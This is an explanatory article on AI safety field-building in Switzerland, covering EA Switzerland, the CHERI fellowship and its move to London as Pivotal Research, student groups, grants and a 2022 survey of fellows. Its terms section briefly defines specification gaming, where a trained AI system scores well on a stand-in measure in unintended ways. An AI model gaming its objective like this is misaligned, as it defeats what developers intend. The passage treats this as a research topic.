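# Grassroots AI safety groups and research programmes in Switzerland

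## The groups, the terms and the kinds of evidence

Since about 2015, volunteers, students and a few paid organisers in Switzerland have tried to bring people into work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this activity grew out of effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. These efforts have produced a summer research programme that later moved to London, student groups in Zurich and Lausanne, and a conference in Zurich. The community is small. EA Switzerland's profile page, *Effective Altruism Switzerland*, lists around 200 active members and two full-time organisers for the national association across all its causes, not just AI.

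### Terms

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Its technical part, AI alignment, is work that aims to make such systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This is hard because developers cannot write down everything they want. They train a system on a stand-in, such as a score or human ratings, and the system may learn to do well on it in ways that nobody wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming. It was a topic in the second week of the *AI Safety Fellowship*, a four-week technical reading group in spring 2026. The policy work, usually called AI governance, covers laws, standards and agreements for those who build or use AI.

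An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population, but from which societies later recovered, would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) ran the summer programme for fellows, who each worked on a research project with a mentor. Despite the organisation's name, CHERI (2023) invited research on global catastrophic risks in general, and its successor lists biosecurity alongside AI. The number of its fellows is therefore not the number of people it trained in AI safety.

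Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose how to do the most good with time and money. The University of Geneva page *Association Étudiants pour l'Altruisme Efficace (EAE)* gives the student group's aim as helping others as much as possible through careers, activities and donations. The movement's causes include biosecurity and animal welfare as well as reducing the risk from AI, so a member of an EA group may have no involvement with AI. Not everyone in AI safety belongs to the movement, either. *Learnings from the Zurich AI Safety Day* explains that the organisers of the 2025 conference preferred the label "AI safety" to "effective altruism" because they wanted to reach people who already work on AI.

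### Why recruit at all

Field-building means bringing people, skills, money and contacts into a field rather than doing its research. Courses, reading groups, conferences and mentored summer projects all count, although a summer project may also produce research.

The argument for recruiting starts from a shortage of people. *Learnings from the Zurich AI Safety Day* describes the AI safety field as "still much too small". If that is right, an organiser who spends a year recruiting two capable researchers may add more research than the organiser could have done alone. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that hosted the Zurich conference with a local group, works on this premise. Its *Networking for impact in AI Safety* says its mission is to give "exceptional people" the knowledge and connections they need to help humanity through the arrival of very powerful AI. The argument holds only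 if the recruits were not already on their way into the field and the field has work for them.

AI safety groups in Switzerland can recruit from ETH Zurich and EPFL, the federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne, which train engineers and computer scientists, and from the Zurich staff of Google DeepMind and other large technology companies. Because the country is rich, groups could also have focused on raising money there. EA Switzerland considered this in its strategy for 2024 but gave priority to recruiting people. It judged that one career change did more good than one signature of the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate part of one's income.

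Funders also favoured work on existential risk. According to EA Switzerland, 80% to 90% of the money behind two programmes that fund EA groups came from the global catastrophic risks team at Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. EA Switzerland added that Open Philanthropy put a much higher monetary value on a person who moved into work on existential risk than on one who moved into causes with nearer-term benefits. EA Switzerland asked whether it was legitimate for funding to steer its work like this, and said it did not want to give up its neutrality between causes.

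### The groups and how they are linked

CHERI began as a project of EA Switzerland, according to *Swiss Existential Risk Initiative*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's online discussion site. CHERI became Pivotal Research in 2024. A later Forum entry, *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)*, describes it as an organisation that works on global catastrophic risks, particularly those from advanced AI and biotechnology.

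EA Switzerland, or EACH, is the national association. EA Geneva and EA Zurich merged to form it, and EA Geneva is still its legal host. There are city groups in Basel, Bern, Geneva, Lausanne and Zurich.

Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS) runs courses, a paper reading group and conferences. The EA Forum also profiles a Zürich AI Alignment Group, which is probably the same group under another name. Its students, researchers and professionals offer an introductory course each semester and a seminar on recent papers. The course is called AGI Safety Fundamentals, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. *AI Safety University Groups*, a post that argues for such student groups, recommends running a local version of the course.

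Safe AI Lausanne (SAIL) is a student association at EPFL. It is also a commission, or sub-group, of EA Lausanne, an association at EPFL and the University of Lausanne.

CHERI and Safe AI Lausanne both started inside EA organisations. Zurich AI Safety has a looser tie to EA. EA Switzerland counts the country's AI safety groups, along with Pivotal Research, among the cause-specific work it supports. Because of these overlaps, adding up the groups' own figures would not give the size of the community. An EPFL student who goes to a Safe AI Lausanne discussion and an EA Lausanne dinner, then spends a summer as a fellow, could be counted three or four times.

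### A short timeline

- **2015.** EA Geneva starts on 13 October.
- **2016.** EA Zurich starts. The strategy paper that records both dates gives no year for the later merger.
- **2021.** CHERI runs its first summer research programme.
- **2023.** CHERI runs an eight-week fellowship in Geneva from 3 July to 27 August. Students set up Safe AI Lausanne, which was still "recently created" when it advertised Safe AI Lausanne's *Panel*, a public discussion on 5 December about the year since ChatGPT's launch.
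- **2024.** CHERI becomes Pivotal Research, and its fourth fellowship takes place in London from 1 July to 30 August. Pivotal Research (2024) named Switzerland's comparatively small network of people working on global catastrophic risk as the main reason for the move. Only the fellowship moved at that point, not the whole organisation.
- **2025.** More than 200 people attend the Zurich AI Safety Day at ETH Zurich on 27 September.
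- **2026.** Safe AI Lausanne starts a fortnightly reading group on 18 March. The organisers of the Zurich conference plan a two-day successor at ETH Zurich for 7 and 8 November and, in *Swiss AI Safety Days 2026* (2026), set a target of more than 300 participants.

### From attendance to an effect on risk

Field-building is meant to work in stages. People attend a course or an event, and some of them gain skills. Some of those people then produce research or find a job in the field, with the aim of making harm from AI less likely. The order can vary. A civil servant, for example, may start working on AI policy without ever having written a paper. People drop out at every stage, so high attendance does not guarantee any reduction in risk.

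EA Switzerland uses a related model for planning, the engagement funnel, in which many people hear of a cause, fewer take part and very few change career. In the association's example of the five steps, someone hears a talk on EA at a Swiss university (audience), subscribes to the newsletter (follower), joins an introductory course (participant), helps an organising team (contributor) and applies for grants or jobs (core). Because the last step is only an application, someone could complete all five without ever working in the field.

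The evidence on the Swiss groups comes in several kinds, and they reach different links.

| Kind of evidence | Furthest link it reaches | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy papers | None; they set out what organisers intend | Whether the plan worked |
| Programme announcements and grant records | Attendance: places on offer and money to pay for them | What participants learned and produced |
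| Event listings | Attendance | Whether people learned anything or came back |
| Conference feedback | Attendance, with contacts and plans as attendees report them | Whether anyone carried out the plans |
| Survey of fellows | Skill and intentions, as fellows judge them | Whether their own judgement is right, and what they did later |
| Traced careers | Research output and jobs | Whether these would have come about anyway |

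Event listings show at best how many people attended a meeting, not what resulted from it. The page for one session of Zurich AI Safety's *Paper Reading Group* shows "23 Went", and the page for Safe AI Lausanne's *AI Safety Reading Group* (2026) shows "7 Went". These figures may count sign-ups rather than attendees.

Conference feedback is a little more informative. After the Zurich AI Safety Day, 85 people, or 34% of attendees, returned the feedback form. *Learnings from the Zurich AI Safety Day* reports that 80% of attendees had decided on concrete next steps, but this figure can only describe those who responded. It also measures only their intentions, and finding out how many acted on them would require a follow-up months later.

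No evidence of any kind covers the last link, between working in AI safety and reducing the risk from AI. A job in AI safety may do little to reduce that risk. EA Switzerland warned that people who come in through a single cause might work in an important area without choosing the most useful work in it. Some jobs could raise the risk, for instance if research meant to make AI systems safer also makes them more capable. Measuring the effect would require comparing the risk from AI with and without the work of a few dozen people, and no method for that exists.

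The organisers also wrote most of the record themselves, and their dependence on grants gives them a reason to report successes. Some have nevertheless been frank about failures. Pivotal Research concluded from its own experience that a seasonal fellowship is not a great way to build a new centre for the field, since it does little to keep people in a place for long. Systematic evaluation came late. EA Switzerland's 2024 strategy shows that it was still working out how to monitor and evaluate its activities.

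### Counterfactuals and selection

Traced careers reach furthest along the chain, but they are also the easiest evidence to misread. Suppose a summer programme admits ten of its fifty applicants. Two years later, seven of the ten work in AI safety, and the organisers report that 70% of their fellows found jobs in the field. But most of the ten already had a research plan and knew people in the field when they applied. If six of the seven would have found such jobs anyway, the programme produced only one job relative to the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it.

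A comparison with the rejected applicants does not solve the problem. Suppose that four of the forty, or 10%, also went on to work in AI safety. The gap between admitted and rejected applicants is then 60 percentage points, and it has two parts:

(70% − 10%) = (70% − 60%) + (60% − 10%)

The 10 points between 70% and 60% are the programme's effect on the students it admitted. The 50 points between 60% and 10% are a selection effect, because the programme chose people who were more likely to enter the field anyway. Organisers can find out the 70% and, with some effort, the 10%. Nobody can observe the 60%, but an evaluator could estimate it by choosing at random among applicants of similar merit, or by comparing those who just got in with those who just missed. With ten fellows a year, the career choices of one or two people would change the result considerably.

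The Swiss organisers did select on such traits. Pivotal Research asked every applicant for a preliminary research proposal and was particularly keen on people with little experience but a deep interest in global catastrophic risk. A programme has room to make a difference to people with little experience, but their deep interest makes it more likely that they would have entered the field anyway. In the same announcement, Pivotal called past fellowships "a significant stepping stone" into careers but gave no comparison group. The organisers of the Zurich conference chose participants from more than 350 applications and aimed for 60% of participants to have experience in AI safety already. A later count of attendees with jobs in the field would therefore include many who had worked in it before the conference.

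A count of jobs can also understate a programme's effect. It misses the benefit when a fellow enters the field a year earlier than she otherwise would have, or becomes a better researcher in a job she would have found anyway. The gain to the field also depends on whom the employer would otherwise have hired. If a fellow takes a post that another qualified candidate would have filled, the field gains only the difference between what the two would do in it, plus any AI safety work the other candidate does elsewhere.

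## The summer research programme in its announcements and grant records

CHERI ran its summer programme three times in Switzerland, from 2021 to 2023, and the fourth took place in London. The organisers' calls for applicants and the funders' notes describe who could apply, what fellows received and how CHERI chose them. Of the Swiss summers, however, only 2022 has a count of both applicants and fellows.

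CHERI designed its first summer programme for students with a tie to Switzerland, but by 2023 applicants did not need one. The table lists the terms for the summers with the fullest records.

| Summer | Place | Length | Who could apply | Stipend | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | No place found | 6 weeks planned | At first, students at Swiss universities and Swiss students abroad | No sum found | Up to 10 planned, 4 added |
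| 2022 | Partly in person | 8 weeks | No rule found | CHF 6,000 | 21 |
| 2023 | Geneva | 8 weeks | Students and recent graduates in any subject | $5,500 | No number found |
| 2024 | London | 9 weeks | Anyone | £5,000 | No number found |
| 2026 | London | 9 weeks | Anyone aged 18 or over | £6,000 or £8,000 | About 25 planned |

### 2021: a pilot for students in Switzerland

The programme's first money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports projects that aim to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In the fund's grant report *May 2021* (2021), Ozzie Gooen explained why it had given $34,064 to Naomi Nederlof of EA Geneva, who was to run a six-week research programme on global catastrophic risks for up to ten students. The grant would help pay the students' stipends.

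Gooen considered the grant safe in some ways and risky in others. EA Geneva had run in-person events before without notable problems, and ten students seemed a manageable number. But nobody had run this programme before, planning was at an early stage, and Nederlof still had to find more advisers for the students.

Gooen was even less certain "how many promising students both belong to universities in Switzerland" and would not end up in a competing programme. Stanford and other centres ran similar programmes and accepted applicants from all over the world.

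Gooen supported the Geneva programme partly because an earlier summer programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, was not running in 2021. He thought that programme had been good but too small. He did not expect the Geneva students' projects to be of much direct use, but valued them as an indication of the students' later work. If the programme went well, groups in other cities could copy it. Elsewhere in the report, Gooen gave ten hours as a typical time for evaluating a $20,000 project, so his view of CHERI probably rests on a day or two of work.

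Gooen also said that EA Geneva had introduced a surprising number of notable researchers to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Most of them had then left Geneva, largely because the organisations working on such questions were elsewhere. The fund therefore knew from the start that a successful programme might mainly supply researchers to other countries.

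CHERI's entry rule was slightly wider than the fund described. Students at Swiss universities and Swiss students abroad could apply, including those starting or finishing their studies that year. The focus on Switzerland seems to have loosened after the fund's decision, because demand from other countries was higher than expected.

Some of that demand came from other summer programmes, which had run out of places and referred students to CHERI. *July 2021*, the fund's next grant report, recorded a second grant, of $11,094, for four extra students referred this way (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021). CHERI had told them it could take them but might not be able to pay them. The grant covered their stipends, working hours and the costs of a retreat.

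Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, was unsure about the quality of such a new programme. She supported the grant because the cancellation in Oxford had probably left too few summer places for students who might become very strong researchers. She also thought some students would benefit just from having a structured setting for research, and she worried that a mix of paid and unpaid fellows would be bad for the group.

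The referrals only partly resolve Gooen's doubt. Good students were looking for places in 2021, but these four came from the overflow of other programmes, so they are weak evidence of how many promising students Switzerland itself had.

The two grants, both for the same summer, totalled $45,158 for up to 14 places, or about $3,200 a place. This is not the full cost of a fellow, since Gooen described the first grant only as a help with stipends. Neither report gives the number of students who took part.

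Nederlof's search for advisers bore on mentoring, which the Long-Term Future Fund considered decisive in programmes of this type. In the May report, another of the fund's managers, Oliver Habryka, assessed AI Safety Camp, where newcomers test whether AI safety research suits them. He had argued earlier that much of a camp's value depends on good mentoring and contact with experienced researchers. When he surveyed some past participants, several reported very substantial benefits, but he remained concerned about the lack of mentors. The fund could not conduct a similar survey for CHERI, which had no past participants yet.

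### 2022 and 2023: from a partly remote summer to Geneva

The second programme ran for eight weeks, from 4 July to 28 August 2022. The figures come from someone involved in running it, and a few may reflect plans from the start of the summer. Fellows met in person for the first week and the last weekend, but did not otherwise have to be in the same place. They could also join two co-working events, and a small group was arranging to stay together.

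Applicants first submitted either a one-page project or five possible research questions. In the second round they had an interview and completed a survey on the quality of their reasoning, which included a short essay. The CHERI team then matched each fellow with a mentor based on the fellow's preferences and the team's contacts. The main subject areas were AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons and climate change.

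About 80 people applied to CHERI's summer programme and 21 took part. The corresponding programmes at Stanford and Cambridge drew about 325 and 650 applications. CHERI had advertised through effective altruism channels, personal messages, a conference at Stanford and Swiss university newsletters. Most applicants who knew little about existential risk research came through the newsletters.

CHERI chose some of its fellows because they were less familiar with existential risk and effective altruism. The organisers considered them a gamble with a potentially high return. People already committed to the field could probably have found a similar opportunity elsewhere, so CHERI deliberately chose some fellows for whom a place would make more difference, accepting that more of its fellows might never enter the field. Their selection also suggests that university newsletters could reach students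 in Switzerland whom the existing network had missed.

The 2023 programme took place entirely in Geneva, and applicants had to be free to work there full-time for all eight weeks. CHERI accepted applications from current and incoming bachelor's, master's and doctoral students in any discipline, and from people who had graduated within the past year. Applicants could come from any country, and CHERI offered help with short-stay visas.

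Applicants had until 16 April to complete a few short tasks, which CHERI expected to take an hour to an hour and a half. Those who got through had a 20-minute interview in the week of 24 April, and CHERI planned to send its final decisions by 28 April. The call promised mentoring by experienced researchers but did not explain how CHERI would match mentors with fellows.

Fellows received $5,500, free accommodation and help with travel costs. The cash was slightly less than in 2022, when fellows received CHF 6,000 (about $6,000). The package was probably more generous, though, because in 2022 the organisers covered travel and accommodation only for the in-person event.

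CHERI particularly wanted fellows interested in governance, citing its close links with policy organisations, but it also expected to take several with more technical projects. It offered desks at a policy hub in Geneva and access to the United Nations library. Gooen had said in 2021 that much of the effective altruism work around Geneva was oriented towards the UN.

### The later grants and the cost of a fellow

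Open Philanthropy recommended two grants for the fellowship totalling $286,500, the largest sum on record for the programme. It listed them under its work to enlarge the community of people who focus on global catastrophic risks. Its grant page does not show how the total was split or which summers the grants paid for.

Without a grant period, dividing $286,500 by a number of fellows would not give a meaningful cost per fellow. If CHERI had taken 21 fellows again in 2023, their stipends would have come to $115,500, or about 40% of the two grants. The rest could have paid for housing and staff that summer or for part of another summer, and the cost per fellow would be different in each case.

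The 2022 stipend bill is easier to work out:

21 fellows × CHF 6,000 = CHF 126,000

To get from there to the full cost of a fellow, an evaluator would have to add everything else that CHERI spent on the programme:

cost per fellow = stipend + (all other costs ÷ number of fellows)

The other costs include travel, accommodation, events, office space, recruitment, staff pay and any payments to mentors. With 21 fellows, each additional CHF 21,000 adds CHF 1,000 to the cost per fellow. The evaluator would also have to decide how much staff time to charge to the fellowship, since CHERI was a project of EA Switzerland and may have shared people and services with it. No published 2022 budget showing these amounts was found.

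In 2024, Pivotal Research advertised for an operations and community manager to work 70% to 100% of full time until September, at a full-time rate of £4,000 to £5,000 a month. Five months on those terms would cost between £14,000 and £25,000, about as much as the stipends of three to five fellows that summer. The programme also employed directors and research managers.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given money to work on existential risk through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A catalogue entry for the fund's *SFF-2021-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2019) contains an AI-generated summary of CHERI's aims but lists no award or amount, so it is weak evidence that CHERI even applied. Tallinn's money may have reached CHERI indirectly, because Bergal and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund had received $675,000 from him through the Survival and Flourishing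 Fund. But the Long-Term Future Fund had many other grantees, and there is no way to tell how much of that money, if any, reached Switzerland.

A later Long-Term Future Fund grant report, *December 2021* (2021), also lists a grant of $305,000 to "EA Switzerland/PIBBSS Fellowship". This money was for a different programme, Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), which brought researchers from fields such as evolutionary biology, neuroscience and linguistics together with AI alignment researchers for 10 to 12 weeks. According to PIBBSS's call for applicants, *What can we learn from biological and social systems about designing beneficial AI systems?*, the organisers ran the 2022 fellowship in partnership with CHERI. Counting this grant as money for CHERI's own summer programme would overstate the fund's known support for that programme almost eightfold.

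### 2024: a new name and a new city

CHERI changed its name to Pivotal Research in the spring of 2024. Tilman Räuker's call for research managers, open until 23 February, still used the old name, but the new one was in place by the time fellowship applications closed on 21 April. The organisation explained that its operations were no longer confined to projects in Switzerland. Nederlof, CHERI's director, became an adviser, and Räuker and the former programme director, Tobias Häberli, took over as co-directors.

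A reader of the announcement asked why the fellowship was moving. The reader pointed out that London offered more contacts and better access to mentors, but already had more projects of this kind. A fellowship there would stand out less from competing research programmes such as ERA and MATS, whereas mainland Europe had less on offer.

Pivotal largely agreed with both sides of this assessment. Its main reason for choosing London was the small Swiss network, but it also wanted fellows to spend the summer in a rich intellectual environment. Mentors played little part in the decision, because Pivotal expected most of them to talk with fellows online wherever the fellows were. The main benefit of London was the people fellows would meet every day while working at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office whose other users included BlueDot Impact and Apollo Research.

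This is the organisers' own account, and no independent one was found. They may have had other reasons that they did not mention, such as costs or funders' preferences. But their explanation fits Gooen's observation three years earlier that researchers whom EA Geneva had introduced to the field were already leaving for organisations elsewhere. Pivotal still saw value in geographical variety and was considering future projects outside the established centres.

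The programme also grew from eight weeks to nine and stopped requiring applicants to be students or recent graduates. Fellows received £5,000, help with travel and accommodation, and free lunch and dinner on weekdays. Research managers helped them revise the proposals they had applied with, find mentors and plan their careers.

The programme narrowed its subjects to technical AI safety, AI governance, and biosecurity with pandemic preparedness. It dropped nuclear weapons and climate change, both main areas in 2022. The total number of fellows is therefore closer to the number trained in AI safety for the London years than for the Swiss years, though the London total still includes biosecurity fellows, who need to be subtracted.

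### The fellowship in 2026

Pivotal no longer runs its fellowship only in summer. It held two rounds in 2025, and the seventh cohort ran from 9 February to 10 April 2026, according to a call by Pivotal Research (2025). That makes the next round, from 29 June to 28 August, the eighth. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for about 25 fellows at LISA. Each would receive £6,000, or £8,000 as a senior fellow, plus meals, travel costs and computing resources. Fellows from outside London would also receive £2,000 towards housing.

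Pivotal Research announced in *Applications Open Pivotal 2025 Q3 Research Fellowship* (2025) that applicants would apply directly to one or more named mentors. Previously, it had chosen the fellows first and then found them mentors. Pivotal expected the new order to produce better-defined projects from the first day. By 2026, the organisers considered a strong match with a mentor often more important than an applicant's general background. Shortlisted applicants recorded a short video interview, completed a work task for the mentor and then had a personal interview.

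Pivotal typically accepts around 3% of applicants, which implies roughly 800 applications for 25 places, ten times as many as CHERI received in 2022. Some of the increase may be because applying took less work. In 2022 even the first round required a project outline or a set of research questions, while in 2026 the main form took most people less than an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. Anyone who recommended a successful applicant could earn $1,000, up from $100 in 2024.

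Fierce competition also strengthens the selection effect, while CHERI's 2022 policy of reserving some places for relative newcomers worked against it. Pivotal still welcomes a wide range of people, and its past fellows include first-year undergraduates and professionals without a degree.

The nine-week programme now lets strong projects continue for up to six months with funding, mentoring and a desk. Häberli and Tilman (2025), in *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, report that about 70% of recent fellows went on to a funded extension. Extensions partly address Pivotal's concern that seasonal fellowships do little to retain people, but they came too late to help Switzerland keep any of CHERI's fellows.

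Biosecurity now has its own programme. Pivotal (2026) scheduled its first Frontier Biodefense Fellowship for 3 August to 2 October at LISA in London, where its other fellowship that summer was also based.

By April 2026 Pivotal counted 129 alumni from seven cohorts, three in Switzerland and four in London, an average of about 18 per cohort. The organisers did not break the total down by year, so it cannot be used to work out the missing figures for 2021 and 2023.

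Most of these announcements and grant notes were written before the fellows started work, so they contain few results. Gooen expected the Long-Term Future Fund to learn within months which students had gone through the 2021 programme and what they had produced, but the fund's next report on CHERI contained no results. More recent calls include some feedback. Fellows rated the programme's quality at 8.8 out of 10, but Häberli and colleagues did not state how many had answered. They cautioned that such scores are easy to game and do not measure the impact of the research.

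## The 2022 survey of summer fellows

In the summer of 2022, the Joint ERI Survey (ERI stands for existential risk initiative) asked fellows at three research programmes, in Switzerland, at Stanford and at Cambridge, about their plans, skills and experience. It is the fullest record found of what CHERI's fellows thought of their programme, and it allows a comparison with fellows elsewhere. Its author, who writes as L Rudolf L, published the results that autumn. They appear in *EA & LW Forums Weekly Summary* (2022), a digest of forum posts from 26 September to 9 October.

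The author, L Rudolf L, declared involvement since September 2021 with one of the three programmes, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, and had helped to design its application process but did not run the fellowship from day to day. The idea for the survey came from a conversation with Naomi Nederlof, CHERI's founder, at a conference in London. People from all three programmes, including Tobias Häberli, later a co-director of Pivotal, then drew up the questions. The organisers were therefore helping to assess their own work, though they published several unflattering results.

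### Who answered

The survey had three questionnaires, for the beginning, middle and end of the summer. Of the 78 fellows across the programmes, 68 (87%) answered at least once and 50 (64%) answered the last questionnaire. L Rudolf L could match only 25 of those 50, about a third of all fellows, to an answer from the beginning, and 29 to one from the middle. Only 20 fellows completed all three questionnaires, even though they were sent reminders and each programme had set aside time for the forms.

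Matching each fellow's answers over time was difficult because the survey was anonymous. A fellow's programme, subject and gender would often have identified them, especially if they were a woman or worked on a less popular subject. Each fellow therefore made up an identifier, either by combining personal details in a way that was hard to reverse or by noting down a random number, and had to re-enter it each time. Anyone who entered it differently the second time looked like a new person. In two cases fellows ended up with the same identifier, which meant discarding four sets of answers.

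Fellows reported their programme only in the last questionnaire, so the 18 people who had answered earlier but skipped that one are missing from every comparison between programmes. If fellows who were disappointed or losing interest were more likely to skip it, the averages are too favourable by an unknown amount.

There must have been very few Swiss fellows with matched answers from the beginning and end. There were at least five, since the results include four whose interest in the field fell sharply and one whose interest rose more than anyone else's. If Swiss fellows made up the same share of the matched answers as of the places, there were about seven. In a group of seven, one person moving from 0.3 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 raises the average by almost 0.09.

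### Applications and places

CHERI was by far the easiest of the three programmes to get into. The figures come from the organisers, and the application counts are approximate.

| | Switzerland | Stanford | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Applications | 80 | 325 | 650 |
| Fellows | 21 | 33 | 24 |
| Fellows as a share of applications | 26% | 10% | 4% |
| Applications per place | 4 | 10 | 27 |
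| Where fellows worked | Mostly remote, with some days together | 12 in person, 21 remote | Together in Cambridge |

These are shares of applicants who became fellows. The share who received an offer would be higher if some people turned a place down.

The work involved in applying is unlikely to explain the gap in applications. Cambridge set an essay that took about two hours, and two people marked each one without knowing who had written it. A reader commenting on *Announcing ERA*, the post in which the Cambridge organisers renamed their programme the Existential Risk Alliance, remembered the application taking a long time and asked for a shorter first stage. Cambridge still attracted eight times as many applications as CHERI. Stanford asked for short written answers and no project proposal.

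Pay does not explain the gap either. CHERI had greatly increased its planned stipend to match those at Stanford and Cambridge. Its CHF 6,000 for a shorter summer came to about $750 a week, the same as Stanford's rate and slightly more than Cambridge's. All but two of the fellows who answered were happy with their stipend.

The programmes did differ in total resources. Cambridge had received nearly $750,000 from Open Philanthropy for its fellowship by July 2022, according to the EA Forum entry *Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative*. DavidNash (2022), in *Monthly Overload of EA*, listed a $400,000 Open Philanthropy grant for Stanford's summer fellowships. CHERI's two Open Philanthropy grants totalled $286,500. These sums may cover different numbers of summers, but Cambridge probably had more to spend on recruitment and staff.

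### Plans for a career

Fellows estimated the probability that they would spend at least five years of their lives in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average was about 0.8 at the start of the summer and did not measurably rise by the end.

Swiss fellows gave estimates about one standard deviation lower, and their estimates changed more over the summer. Four fell significantly, but the largest increase in any of the three programmes was also among the Swiss estimates.

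L Rudolf L concluded from the flat average not that the programmes had no effect, but that, with the possible exception of CHERI, they did not generally change fellows' commitment by much. One possible reason was a ceiling effect, because people who start at 0.8 have little room to go up.

The unchanged average also does not show whether the programme worked, because fellows who answered at the start already knew they would spend the summer in it. If they judged its likely effect well, their first answers already included it. Suppose each fellow thought she was equally likely to end the summer with a 0.9 or a 0.7 chance of a career in the field. Each should have answered 0.8 at the start, and if half ended at 0.9 and half at 0.7, the average would still be 0.8. Yet without the programme, all of them might have been at 0.6. To estimate the effect, the organisers would have needed answers from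 before fellows knew they had a place, or from similar people who did not get one.

A sharp fall is not necessarily a failure, either. Someone who finds out in eight weeks that research on existential risk does not suit them has lost little time, and may leave a later job or doctoral place to somebody better suited. But it can also mean that a capable person had a discouraging summer. The fellows' numbers do not show which of these happened.

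Results from a fellowship at the University of Chicago that summer suggest that newcomers' views can change a good deal. The fellowship recruited only the university's own students, and about two thirds of its fellows were new to effective altruism or existential risk. Its organiser, who used a different questionnaire, reported that newcomers came to think the work far more important, and that many now intended to do it. Nandini Shiralkar of the Cambridge programme called this very promising. She added that Cambridge, which had more than 650 applications for about 24 places, might have selected more strongly for people who were already engaged. That would leave fewer fellows whose views could change.

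Fellows most often ranked AI as the greatest existential risk, both at the start and at the end. Climate change fell in the ranking over the summer. Research roles, often starting with a doctorate, were the most common next step fellows were considering, followed by technical AI alignment and community-building. The organisers did not ask about next steps again at the end, which L Rudolf L regretted.

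### What fellows would have done instead

The first questionnaire also asked fellows what they would have done if the programme had turned them down. They answered in their own words, and the author sorted the answers into categories. When a fellow named several alternatives, the author split one point equally among them.

The most common answer was an internship unrelated to effective altruism or existential risk. Others would have done research or studied on their own, taken a job in effective altruism outside existential risk, or done nothing for their careers that summer. Some who planned independent research mentioned grants from people who distributed money for FTX.

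Many fellows therefore expected that, without the programme, they would have spent the summer away from the field or without a mentor. This is better evidence that the programme made a difference than the career estimates are, but it only concerns one summer. A student who spends July and August at a software company can still start a doctorate in AI safety in the autumn. Fellows were also describing a choice they no longer had to make, and they were answering organisers who had just given them a place.

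A place in another existential risk programme was not among the most common alternatives. This is relevant to CHERI's decision to admit relative newcomers on the grounds that committed applicants had a better chance of finding something similar. Only 10% of applications at Stanford and 4% at Cambridge led to a place, so even a committed applicant could easily have missed out.

### Research skills and mentors

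At the beginning and end of the summer, fellows rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would feel doing a research project of at least a year, such as a doctorate, with a mentor but largely on their own ideas. The average hardly changed. Many fellows became slightly more comfortable and a few became much less so. L Rudolf L suggested that those few may have had "a rude awakening to the realities of research" and warned organisers to watch for demotivation and burnout.

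Fellows answered the same question about entrepreneurial projects, such as starting an organisation or running a large conference. None of the three programmes was designed to teach these skills, so the answers served as a rough control. Comfort with such projects rose more than comfort with research in all three programmes. The small gains in research confidence may therefore have come from general experience rather than the training.

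At the end, fellows compared how much they had learned about research with what they would expect to learn from an academic internship of similar length. Those who had never done such an internship had to imagine one. The average answer was 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 meant the same amount. That is a respectable result for young programmes if the fellows were right, but a fellow with no firm opinion who chose a number near the scale's midpoint of 5.5 would have given much the same answer.

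Fellows named learning to do research as one of the most valuable parts of the programme, alongside networking and becoming stronger candidates for academic jobs. Yet they felt no more comfortable doing research than before. L Rudolf L considered two main explanations. Fellows may have become better researchers and also discovered how hard research is, in which case comfort is a poor measure of skill. Or they may not have improved much but wanted to believe that they had. Many had also started out confident, which left less room for an increase. Mentors' ratings of the same fellows at the start and end would have helped to decide between these explanations, but the survey did not include mentors.

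Nearly all fellows found their mentors friendly. Their ratings of how useful the mentors were formed two clusters, one high and one lower. The author thought the wording might explain this, because the lowest score was labelled "not very useful" instead of something harsher, and some fellows may have gone by the label and others by the number. Swiss mentors scored slightly lower on average for both usefulness and friendliness, though the scores varied widely. Fellows who gave their mentor full marks for both came disproportionately from Stanford and Cambridge. This would fit the difficulty of finding advisers that the Long-Term Future Fund had noted in 2021, but both the difference and the group were small.

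The organisers also asked fellows how many working hours they had lost to problems caused by the programme. Three Swiss fellows gave figures between 30 and 100 hours, so they may have lost between a tenth and a third of the roughly 320 hours in eight full-time weeks. CHERI had 21 fellows, so at least one in seven of those who answered reported losses on this scale. The highest figure, 200 hours, came from a Cambridge fellow who gave the programme 1 out of 10 for research skills but 7 out of 10 for enjoyment. The three Swiss fellows also seemed to have enjoyed themselves otherwise. Some fellows may have misread the question and estimated how many hours they would have saved in perfect circumstances.

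### Meeting in person

The clearest differences in the survey were between fellows who worked remotely all summer and those who met at least some of the time.

| | Fully remote | Partly or fully in person |
|---|---|---|
| Other fellows they would ask for a career favour | 4 | about 10 |
| Other fellows they expected to keep in touch with | 2 | about 5 |

A career favour meant something like an introduction, advice on an application or comments on a draft. In a cohort the size of CHERI's, ten people would be half the other fellows. Remote fellows also felt much less part of a community. Women, who made up 14% to 30% of fellows depending on the programme, would ask as many people for favours as men would.

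CHERI had wanted to test whether a partly in-person summer brought most of the benefit of a fully in-person one. On these measures it did, and L Rudolf L called the answers about community moderate evidence for the idea. This would be useful to organisers with little money, because bringing fellows together for a week and a weekend costs far less than housing them for two months. CHERI still ran its whole programme in person the following year.

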